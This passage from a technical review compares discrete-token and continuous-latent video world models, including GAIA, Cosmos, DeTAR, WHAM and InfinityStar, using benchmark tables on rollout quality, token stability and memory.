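All of Parisot and colleagues' models are tiny. Their largest budget, 30 PFLOPs, is about what a single A100 GPU could theoretically perform in two minutes, while Orbis trained for around 8,000 GPU-hours on the same type of GPU. The token models' advantage was largest at the smallest budgets and shrank with more training, most visibly in the maze. In Meyer and colleagues' grid worlds, the discrete model's lead also disappeared once the networks were large enough. A large continuous model might therefore overtake the token models, but the curves in Parisot and colleagues' study don't extend far enough to show this. The four designs have not been compared at a larger scale.

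The benefit of a discrete code may also depend on model size. *BitDance* (2026), a paper on an image generator, found that larger vocabularies helped most when the Transformer was also made larger. The Orbis tokenizer test used small models, so a larger Orbis-MG might have gained more from extra bits than the table suggests. At full size, however, the continuous Orbis still performed better.

Orbis was also trained with noise in its history, unlike the continuous models in Pac-Man and the maze. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on simulated orbits, described earlier, the continuous models overtook the token models only when they were trained with such noise. Parisot and colleagues did not try this, but it could help the flow models in the maze. It would probably help less in Pac-Man, where the palette already removes small errors and whole ghosts go missing.

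### What kind of randomness

Direct tests in Pac-Man found that randomness had a large effect. Changing one ghost from random to fleeing raised the whole-frame flow model's score from 60 to 99 per cent, level with the token models. With three or five ghosts, fleeing helped the flow models and hurt the token models, which narrowed the gap between them.

The team offers two explanations and calls both speculative. A flow model may produce sharper frames when only one future is likely, and a fleeing ghost usually has one best move. Or the flow model may learn a smooth rule for moving away from Pac-Man, while random movement follows no such rule. In a separate finding, token models did worse with several fleeing ghosts. This fits the second explanation, because the rule depends on distance and token indices don't encode distance.

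Driving is more like the fleeing ghosts than the random ones. In the fifth of a second between two Orbis frames, nearly everything on the road moves smoothly. The large uncertainties, such as what street appears after a turn, don't have a small set of valid outcomes. This would favour flow matching, but neither team tested this explanation on video, for instance by comparing scenes with predictable and unpredictable traffic.

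Flow matching can work when several futures are possible, as the worked example of a sphere going left or right showed, but its performance depends on the design. In a synthetic test with several valid futures, a flow-matching design adapted to high-dimensional features reduced the error in covering those futures from 14.4 to 4.3 (*Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling*, 2026). Parisot and colleagues tested one flow design for each way of filling in a frame and varied only its sampling settings.

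### The order of generation and the decoding rule

The Orbis comparison used masked generation for its discrete codes, and results from image generation suggest that this is the weaker method for them. *Hyperspherical Latents Improve Continuous-Token Autoregressive Generation* (2025) reports that token-by-token generation consistently beats masked generation when the latents are discrete, in models from 166 million to 3.1 billion weights, and that masked generation does better when they are continuous. The paper suggests this is because continuous vectors can drift in length from one generation step to the next, while the class probabilities used for discrete codes always add up to one.

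Evidence from the commercial game *Bleeding Edge* is closer to world models. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (Stevenson, Bignell and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that use the same lossy tokenizer. WHAM predicts the 540 tokens of a frame one by one. WHAM-RT drafts the whole frame in a single pass, and a smaller network then redraws random subsets of it. WHAM-RT is 79 times as fast. The table gives FVD at different rollout lengths, at ten frames per second, for both models and for a WHAM-RT trained on a random 28 hours of play instead of a year.

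| Frames | WHAM | WHAM-RT, one year | WHAM-RT, 28 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48.6 | 57.4 | 65.9 |
| 300 | 126.9 | 211.3 | 230.8 |
| 600 | 189.4 | 357.1 | 275.9 |
| 900 | 243.7 | 488.5 | 297.7 |

After a minute and a half, the faster generator had twice the FVD of the slower one, though both used identical tokens. The method of filling in a frame can therefore change a long rollout as much as one might expect a change of latent to. However, WHAM-RT also compresses its history before the redrawing, which may account for part of the gap. In the last column, less training data made short rollouts worse and long ones much better, so the choice of training data alone can change long-horizon FVD by nearly 200 points.

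Stevenson and colleagues also found that many rounds of redrawing at low temperature gave worse results than a few, probably because repetition favours static, highly probable scenes. This is the same symptom seen in Orbis-MG, but in a different game and with a rule that picks the positions at random. No one has run the obvious test, a patch-by-patch token model on the Orbis tokenizer.

### What each measure rewards

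The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. Orbis won on FVD, and the Pac-Man token models won on validity, which FVD does not measure. But the measure cannot be the only reason, because token models led on FVD at small budgets in the maze study.

The Orbis study's only numerical test of the discrete model's dynamics is the copying rate. Its comparison of driving paths covers only Vista, GEM and the continuous Orbis. Orbis-MG's high FVD could reflect flicker and poor texture, wrong movement, or both. Path scores can also miss differences in speed. Feng and Ao used real videos that followed a changed speed command to different degrees. The score that Orbis 2 uses did not improve as the videos obeyed more of the command, because it rescales each path before comparing it.

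Nobody has measured the calibration of either driving model. Mousakhan and colleagues write that Orbis's varied rollouts do not seem to follow the true probabilities, and larger models have the same weakness. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) had six leading video generators produce 32 videos each of events with known odds, such as a die roll or a ball falling through pegs. For most combinations of generator and event, the outcomes differed significantly from those odds, and Google's Veo 3.1 generated the same die roll every time. FVD is poorly suited to detecting this because it pools a whole dataset, and each video can look real even if the die lands on the same face in all of them.

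## Designs that combine tokens with a continuous decoder

A world model can use both tokens and continuous latents, which the studies in the previous section treated as alternatives. A dynamics model predicts tokens that represent what happens, such as a car braking or a ball bouncing. A separate diffusion or flow-matching model, the renderer, turns the tokens into video with texture, light and fine movement.

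Combining tokens with a continuous decoder should allow the tokens to be few and easy to predict without making the pictures blurry, because the decoder fills in plausible detail. Flaws in the picture also stay out of later predictions, provided that the dynamics model reads only its own tokens. But the decoder cannot recover an event that the tokens omit. If they leave out a distant pedestrian, it draws an empty road, or perhaps a pedestrian who was never there.

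### GAIA-1's diffusion decoder

*GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, built at the driving company Wayve. Its tokenizer turns a frame of 288 × 512 pixels into 576 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, which takes about 470 times fewer bits. The tokenizer is also trained to match the features of a pretrained vision network, so patches of the same kind, such as road, sky or vehicles, get similar codewords. A Transformer with 6.5 billion weights then predicts the tokens one at a time from up to four seconds of history, the car's speed and steering, and optional text.

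The Transformer predicts tokens for 6.25 frames per second. The renderer, a diffusion model with 2.6 billion weights, produces video at 25 frames per second, so three out of four frames in the finished video have no tokens of their own.

The tokenizer also has an image decoder, but it decodes each frame separately, which makes its videos inconsistent over time, so Hu and colleagues used it only for training. The renderer denoises seven frames together, which keeps them consistent but makes them follow the tokens less closely. To balance the two, the team averaged the joint result with a frame-by-frame result in a random quarter of the denoising steps. The finished video can still differ from what the dynamics model predicted.

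The renderer does not correct errors in the predicted dynamics either. When the Transformer always chose the most probable token, its predictions got stuck in repetitive loops, similar to the copying in Orbis-MG. When it sampled from all 8,192 codewords, an improbable token could lead the rollout into unfamiliar states. Sampling from the 50 most probable tokens gave sequences about as varied as real ones.

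The evidence for long rollouts consists of example videos, some minutes long. Hu and colleagues also accurately predicted the final model's loss from training runs that used less than a twentieth of its computation, as is possible with language models. But that loss measures prediction one step ahead from real histories, not over long rollouts.

### The two branches of Cosmos

NVIDIA released the first version of Cosmos, a family of video models for robotics and driving, in January 2025. One branch predicted discrete tokens and the other ran diffusion on continuous latents. The discrete tokenizer compressed video so strongly that the token branch's output could look blurred. To improve picture quality, NVIDIA added a diffusion model that converted the predicted tokens into the continuous latents used by the other branch.

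*Semantic Delta Tokens for Autoregressive Video Generation* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for both branches on WorldBench. In this benchmark, a model continues a video of moving objects and is scored from 0 to 1 on how much the objects' outlines overlap with the true ones. Over 33 frames, the token model (5 billion weights) scored 0.423 and the diffusion model (7 billion) scored 0.451. The token model scored higher in one of the four categories, physical support between objects. Jia and colleagues write that the token model is limited to 33 frames because it uses many tokens per frame, so the branches can't be compared over longer horizons.

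### DeTAR: 32 tokens for each third of a second

Jia and colleagues' own system, DeTAR, uses far fewer tokens. It takes every eighth frame of a 24-frame-per-second video, so neighbouring keyframes are a third of a second apart. SigLIP2, a frozen vision network, converts each keyframe into 1,404 to 1,680 feature vectors. Then 32 learned queries collect information from two neighbouring keyframes, and finite scalar quantisation (FSQ) rounds each result to one of 25,000 codes, using six dimensions with 8, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5 levels.

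During DeTAR's training, a decoder receives the first keyframe's features and the 32 tokens, and infers the second keyframe's features. Because the decoder already has the first keyframe, the tokens need to encode only the change. They take about 1,400 bits per second of video, compared with 46,800 for GAIA-1, but the two figures are not directly comparable because DeTAR's tokens cannot be interpreted without a starting frame.

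The dynamics model is Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that also accepts images, with the 25,000 codes added to its vocabulary. It receives the first frame and predicts 480 tokens for a five-second clip. The renderer, a modified version of the video diffusion model Wan2.2-5B, takes the first frame's features, the tokens and any text prompt as input. The tokenizer's own decoder is used only during training.

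### Tokens that flip under barely visible noise

The obvious way to train this tokenizer is to minimise the squared error between predicted and true features. But little changes in a third of a second, and the features also contain noise, so the noise can outweigh the real change. Jia and colleagues therefore compare features through a frozen codebook of 16,384 entries taken from X-Omni, an image generator. For each patch of the second keyframe, with true features $z$, the target is a set of probabilities over the codebook $\mathcal{C}$:

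$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\cos(\phi(z), \mathcal{C})/\tau\right)$$

Here $\phi$ projects the features into the codebook's space, $\cos$ measures their similarity to every entry, and $\tau = 0.03$ concentrates the probability on the most similar entries. The predicted features give a second set of probabilities, $q$, and the main loss is $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. If, for example, the similarities to two entries are 0.80 and 0.71, the first entry is $e^{3} \approx 20$ times as probable as the second. Noise that lowers all similarities equally leaves the target unchanged, whereas a squared error on the features would include that noise.

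To test the result, the team took 1,000 high-resolution videos, disturbed each frame separately and counted how many tokens changed. At the weakest setting the PSNR stayed above 41 dB, so the disturbance was hard to see. The table gives the percentage of tokens that changed, with X-Omni's ordinary image tokens in the last column.

| Disturbance | Trained on squared error | Trained on codebook probabilities | X-Omni |
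|---|---|---|---|
| Video compression, weakest | 77.3 | 47.0 | 33.3 |
| Shot noise, weakest | 75.5 | 41.1 | 31.1 |
| Brightness, weakest | 66.9 | 27.2 | 15.1 |
| Contrast, weakest | 69.5 | 23.8 | 16.0 |
| All types, average of four strengths | 78.2 | 49.9 | 33.4 |

The new loss greatly reduces token flips, but half the tokens still flip on average, partly because a token changes whenever any of its six rounded numbers does. If the six numbers changed independently, a token flip rate of 47 per cent would correspond to about 10 per cent for each number, and 77 per cent to about 22. The flip rate also counts a move to a neighbouring level the same as a jump across the range, so it overstates the change in meaning.

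Token flips in the training data, like those in the earlier example of an image patch close to a codebook boundary, limit how well any dynamics model can predict the tokens. Jia and colleagues tested the effect of this by training two dynamics models that differed only in the tokenizer. With the squared-error tokenizer, the example videos show implausible motion and lose subtle movements. Jia and colleagues report no scores for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

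Squared error does not always produce fragile tokens. The team also trained a smaller tokenizer with squared error on pixels, using simulated videos of moving balls and squares. Changing only the objects' colours left 93 to 98 per cent of the tokens the same. These videos contain no camera noise, and the tokenizer was trained on objects in random colours. Such a tokenizer also encodes changes between keyframes. A recoloured ball has the same colour in both keyframes, whereas separate noise in each frame creates a false change between them.

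### DeTAR trained on its own rollouts

DeTAR's dynamics model first learns from 5.7 million unlabelled clips with teacher forcing. In the next stage, a "student" receives the true tokens of one second and samples the following two seconds. A frozen copy of the model, the "teacher", reads the student's output but also has the true tokens of the two seconds before. Let $T_n$ be the teacher's probabilities over the 25,000 codes at the $n$-th of the $N$ sampled tokens, and $S_n$ the student's. The loss is:

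$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}(T_n \,\|\, S_n)$$

DeTAR's student trains on histories that contain its own mistakes, as in Talvitie's hallucinated replay. But its teacher continues from the student's history rather than the recorded one, which should avoid the problem Talvitie's method had with stochastic worlds. Jia and colleagues count this training method as an advantage of tokens, because a token model outputs its full probability distribution, which makes the student and teacher easy to compare.

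On WorldBench, the training raised DeTAR's score over 121 frames (about five seconds) from 0.366 to 0.480. The score rose most in permanence, the category about objects that go out of sight.

| Model | 33 frames | 121 frames | Permanence, 121 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1, tokens | 0.423 | | |
| Cosmos-1-7B, continuous | 0.451 | 0.257 | 0.328 |
| DeTAR before training on rollouts | 0.545 | 0.366 | 0.494 |
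| DeTAR after | 0.620 | 0.480 | 0.755 |

Cosmos-1-7B lost 43 per cent of its score between 33 and 121 frames. DeTAR lost 33 per cent before the extra training and 23 per cent after it. In the category that tests scale, however, DeTAR ended at 0.203, only slightly above Cosmos-1-7B's 0.189.

The comparison with Cosmos does not isolate the effect of tokens. DeTAR starts from a pretrained language model, and its training data include about 400,000 simulated clips, many of which show objects falling or colliding. WorldBench also uses simulated scenes. The comparison of DeTAR before and after rollout training is cleaner because the tokenizer and renderer stay the same.

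On simulated videos of balls and squares, the dynamics model predicted 89.8 per cent of tokens correctly when given true histories. In rollouts from the first frame, its accuracy was 78.1 per cent before training on rollouts and 88.4 per cent after, so the training almost stopped mistakes from causing further mistakes. For these videos, the team adapted the method by giving the teacher the true tokens, which works because these worlds have only one correct outcome.

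With one token in ten wrong, almost every rollout of 160 to 192 tokens contains an error. Yet frames rendered from the predicted tokens reached a PSNR of 38.1 dB, compared with 40.2 dB for frames rendered from the true tokens. Many of the wrong tokens must have little effect on the frames, perhaps because neighbouring FSQ codes describe similar movements. However, PSNR is not a strict test here, because most of each frame is plain background.

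### What the renderer adds

Jia and colleagues also measured how much the tokens contribute to the motion in the final video. They rendered the tokens of existing videos with a changed first frame and scored how closely each new video followed the original movement. The score was 80.6 with the tokens and 54.7 for a renderer trained the same way but without them.

DeTAR, which adds a token model to Wan2.2-5B, scored 48.1 on Physics-IQ Verified, a test of physical plausibility, while Wan2.2-5B alone scored 21.2. On another benchmark, DeTAR's visual quality score was slightly lower, at 80.4 against 81.3. DeTAR's renderer had also trained on two million additional clips with a lot of movement, which could account for some of the improvement in physical plausibility.

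For longer videos, the renderer works in five-second segments and starts each one from the last frame of the previous segment. The dynamics model never receives these frames and keeps only the first frame of the video and all its own tokens. If the renderer draws a ball slightly too far left, the next tokens still describe the change from where the ball should have been, and nothing corrects the difference. DeTAR has kept subjects and scenes consistent over 25 seconds after training on five-second clips, but the scores for those videos measure consistency and image quality, so they would not detect a ball in the wrong place.

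### Which tokens decide the motion

A similar division of labour can arise inside a model that uses only tokens. In *Hierarchy in Motion*, Wickremasinghe, Nadir and colleagues (2026) studied InfinityStar, which generates a five-second clip as a pyramid of 14 token maps. The coarsest map has one token for each of 20 time steps, and the finest has a 30 × 53 grid of tokens for each. Each level adds detail to the earlier levels without revising them.

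They first decoded clips from the coarse levels alone. The direction of motion became recognisable at level 5 (counting from 0), the layout at level 8 and fine detail at level 11. To find out which levels determine the motion, they generated two clips from the same first frame, text and random seed but with different camera commands. They then copied the coarse tokens of one clip into the other and let the model generate the rest.

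Levels 0 to 2 were enough to transfer ordinary camera movements, but the largest movements also needed level 3. When the model received a command to pan left with the coarse tokens of a pan to the right, the camera panned right, so the model had fixed the motion before decoding the picture.

Wickremasinghe and colleagues confirmed this by feeding the camera command to different levels and measuring how far the generated camera's rotation strayed from the command:

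| Levels that receive the command | Share of the clip's tokens | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.0° |
| 5 to 13 | 98.5% | 18.4° |
| 1 to 3 | 0.7% | 7.0° |
| All | 100% | 6.7° |

For extreme commands such as a 90° pan, giving the command to every level still helped. The error on rotations was 11.1°, compared with 13.5° when only levels 1 to 3 received the command. The level numbers may differ in other models, but the result suggests that an error in a few hundred coarse tokens can redirect a whole clip, while errors in the tens of thousands of fine tokens mostly affect its appearance.

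### Stored tokens as a memory

InfinityStar generates long videos clip by clip, and each clip has access only to the one before it. If the camera turns away for longer than one clip, the model generates a different room when the camera turns back. Wickremasinghe and colleagues gave it a memory by storing levels 0 to 10 of each clip's token pyramid, which takes 88 KB, about a twelfth of the full pyramid. The memory leaves out the finest three levels, which hold 82 per cent of the tokens, because the model can regenerate them.

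Reusing the stored tokens unchanged fails because levels 1 to 3 also contain the old camera movement. A clip recorded while turning right makes the camera turn right again when it should turn back. On returns with a turning camera, scored against real footage, reusing the tokens unchanged gave a PSNR of 11.9 dB, hardly better than the 11.6 dB without a memory. Decoding the stored clip, reordering its frames to follow the new camera path and encoding them again gave 21.8 dB. The model then generates the new clip with the re-encoded coarse tokens fixed.

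In the main test, the camera turned right, back, left and back over 20 seconds in each of eight scenes. The table compares several memory stores by their PSNR gain over using no memory and by how far the camera was from its starting direction on the two returns.

| Store | Size | Gain | Camera error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, levels 0 to 10 | 88 KB | 10.2 dB | 5.2° and 3.1° |
| The same, with fine detail redrawn before reuse | 88 KB | 10.3 dB | 0.6° and 0.7° |
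| JPEG images | 84 KB | 8.6 dB | 17° and 15° |
| Continuous latents | 75 KB | 6.9 dB | 30° and 17° |
| Lossless frames | 99 MB | 11.0 dB | |

Tokens clearly beat continuous latents here, but mainly because they compress better. The finest grid has 31,800 positions per clip, so at 16 bits per number a 75 KB store holds little more than one number per position. The continuous version must have lost a great deal to fit. With more storage the gap would probably shrink, as the result for lossless frames suggests. UCM, a model trained specifically to remember scenes, returned to the starting view with a PSNR only 0.8 dB below that of the token store. Token memory takes little storage and needs no training, but these tests do not show that continuous models must forget.

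### What the large systems chose

Most of the large systems that began with tokens have since moved to continuous latents.

| Line | Earlier design | Later design |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (Wayve) | Tokens with a diffusion renderer, 2023 | Continuous latents with flow matching, GAIA-2, 2025 |
| Genie (Google DeepMind) | Tokens with masked generation, 2024 | Diffusion on latents, Genie 2, 2024 |
| Cosmos (NVIDIA) | A token branch and a continuous branch, 2025 | Continuous latents in versions 2 and 2.5, 2025 |
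| Dreamer | Categorical latents, 2020 to 2023 | Continuous latents, Dreamer 4, 2025 |
| WHAM (Microsoft) | Tokens predicted one by one, 2025 | Tokens predicted in parallel, WHAM-RT, 2026 |

Wayve's stated reason for using a continuous latent space is image quality. Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *GAIA-2* that it improves temporal smoothness and reconstruction fidelity. Smoothness could refer to dynamics, but it could equally mean less flicker, which one would expect if tokens flip between nearly identical frames. They also say that packing more information into fewer latents helps the model capture temporal dynamics, but that argument is about the size of the code and could apply to tokens as well.

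GAIA-2 also changed the training data, the size of the dynamics model and the way it fills in a frame, so its progress over GAIA-1 cannot be credited to continuous latents alone. James (2025) reported in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that Wayve has since launched GAIA-3 for testing driving software. MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely* gives its size as 15 billion parameters, about double that of GAIA-2, with a tokenizer also twice as large for a more faithful representation. It is unclear from these figures whether GAIA-3 still uses continuous latents.

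Genie's developers originally chose tokens partly for picture quality, because compression made the video easier to generate well. Genie 2 replaced them with latent diffusion. Google has said much more about what Genie 3 and Genie 4, the newest version, do than about how they represent a frame, so they offer little evidence for either approach. Cosmos 3, released in 2026, also offers little evidence. Its larger version scored 39.5 on Physics-IQ Verified, behind DeTAR's 48.1, but the two systems differ in almost every way.

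Other design choices were made for speed. GAIA-1 could not run in real time because it produced tokens one by one. Microsoft kept WHAM's tokenizer in WHAM-RT and made the model faster by changing how it fills in each frame, but long rollouts got worse. Models with continuous latents can also be fast, since Dreamer 4 uses them and runs in real time on a single graphics processor.

A hybrid gets no such advantage if it has to render every frame. In the test with changed first frames, DeTAR took 1.44 seconds to render one frame, roughly 35 times too slow for live video. A planner could skip rendering and work directly on the tokens, but with DeTAR's tokens it would have to add up every change since the first frame, which Micheli and colleagues found hard for the Transformer in Δ-IRIS.

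**Dynamics** is given as a reason less often, and mostly in favour of tokens. The DreamerV2 team reported more accurate predictions with categorical latents. Jia and colleagues argue that a single diffusion model mixes up motion and appearance and therefore handles physics poorly. Hu and colleagues chose tokens for GAIA-1 because they turn the future into a next-token problem, which work on language models had shown how to scale. DeTAR goes further and starts from a trained language model. The availability of training methods and existing models could justify tokens even if tokens had no effect on how errors grow in a rollout.
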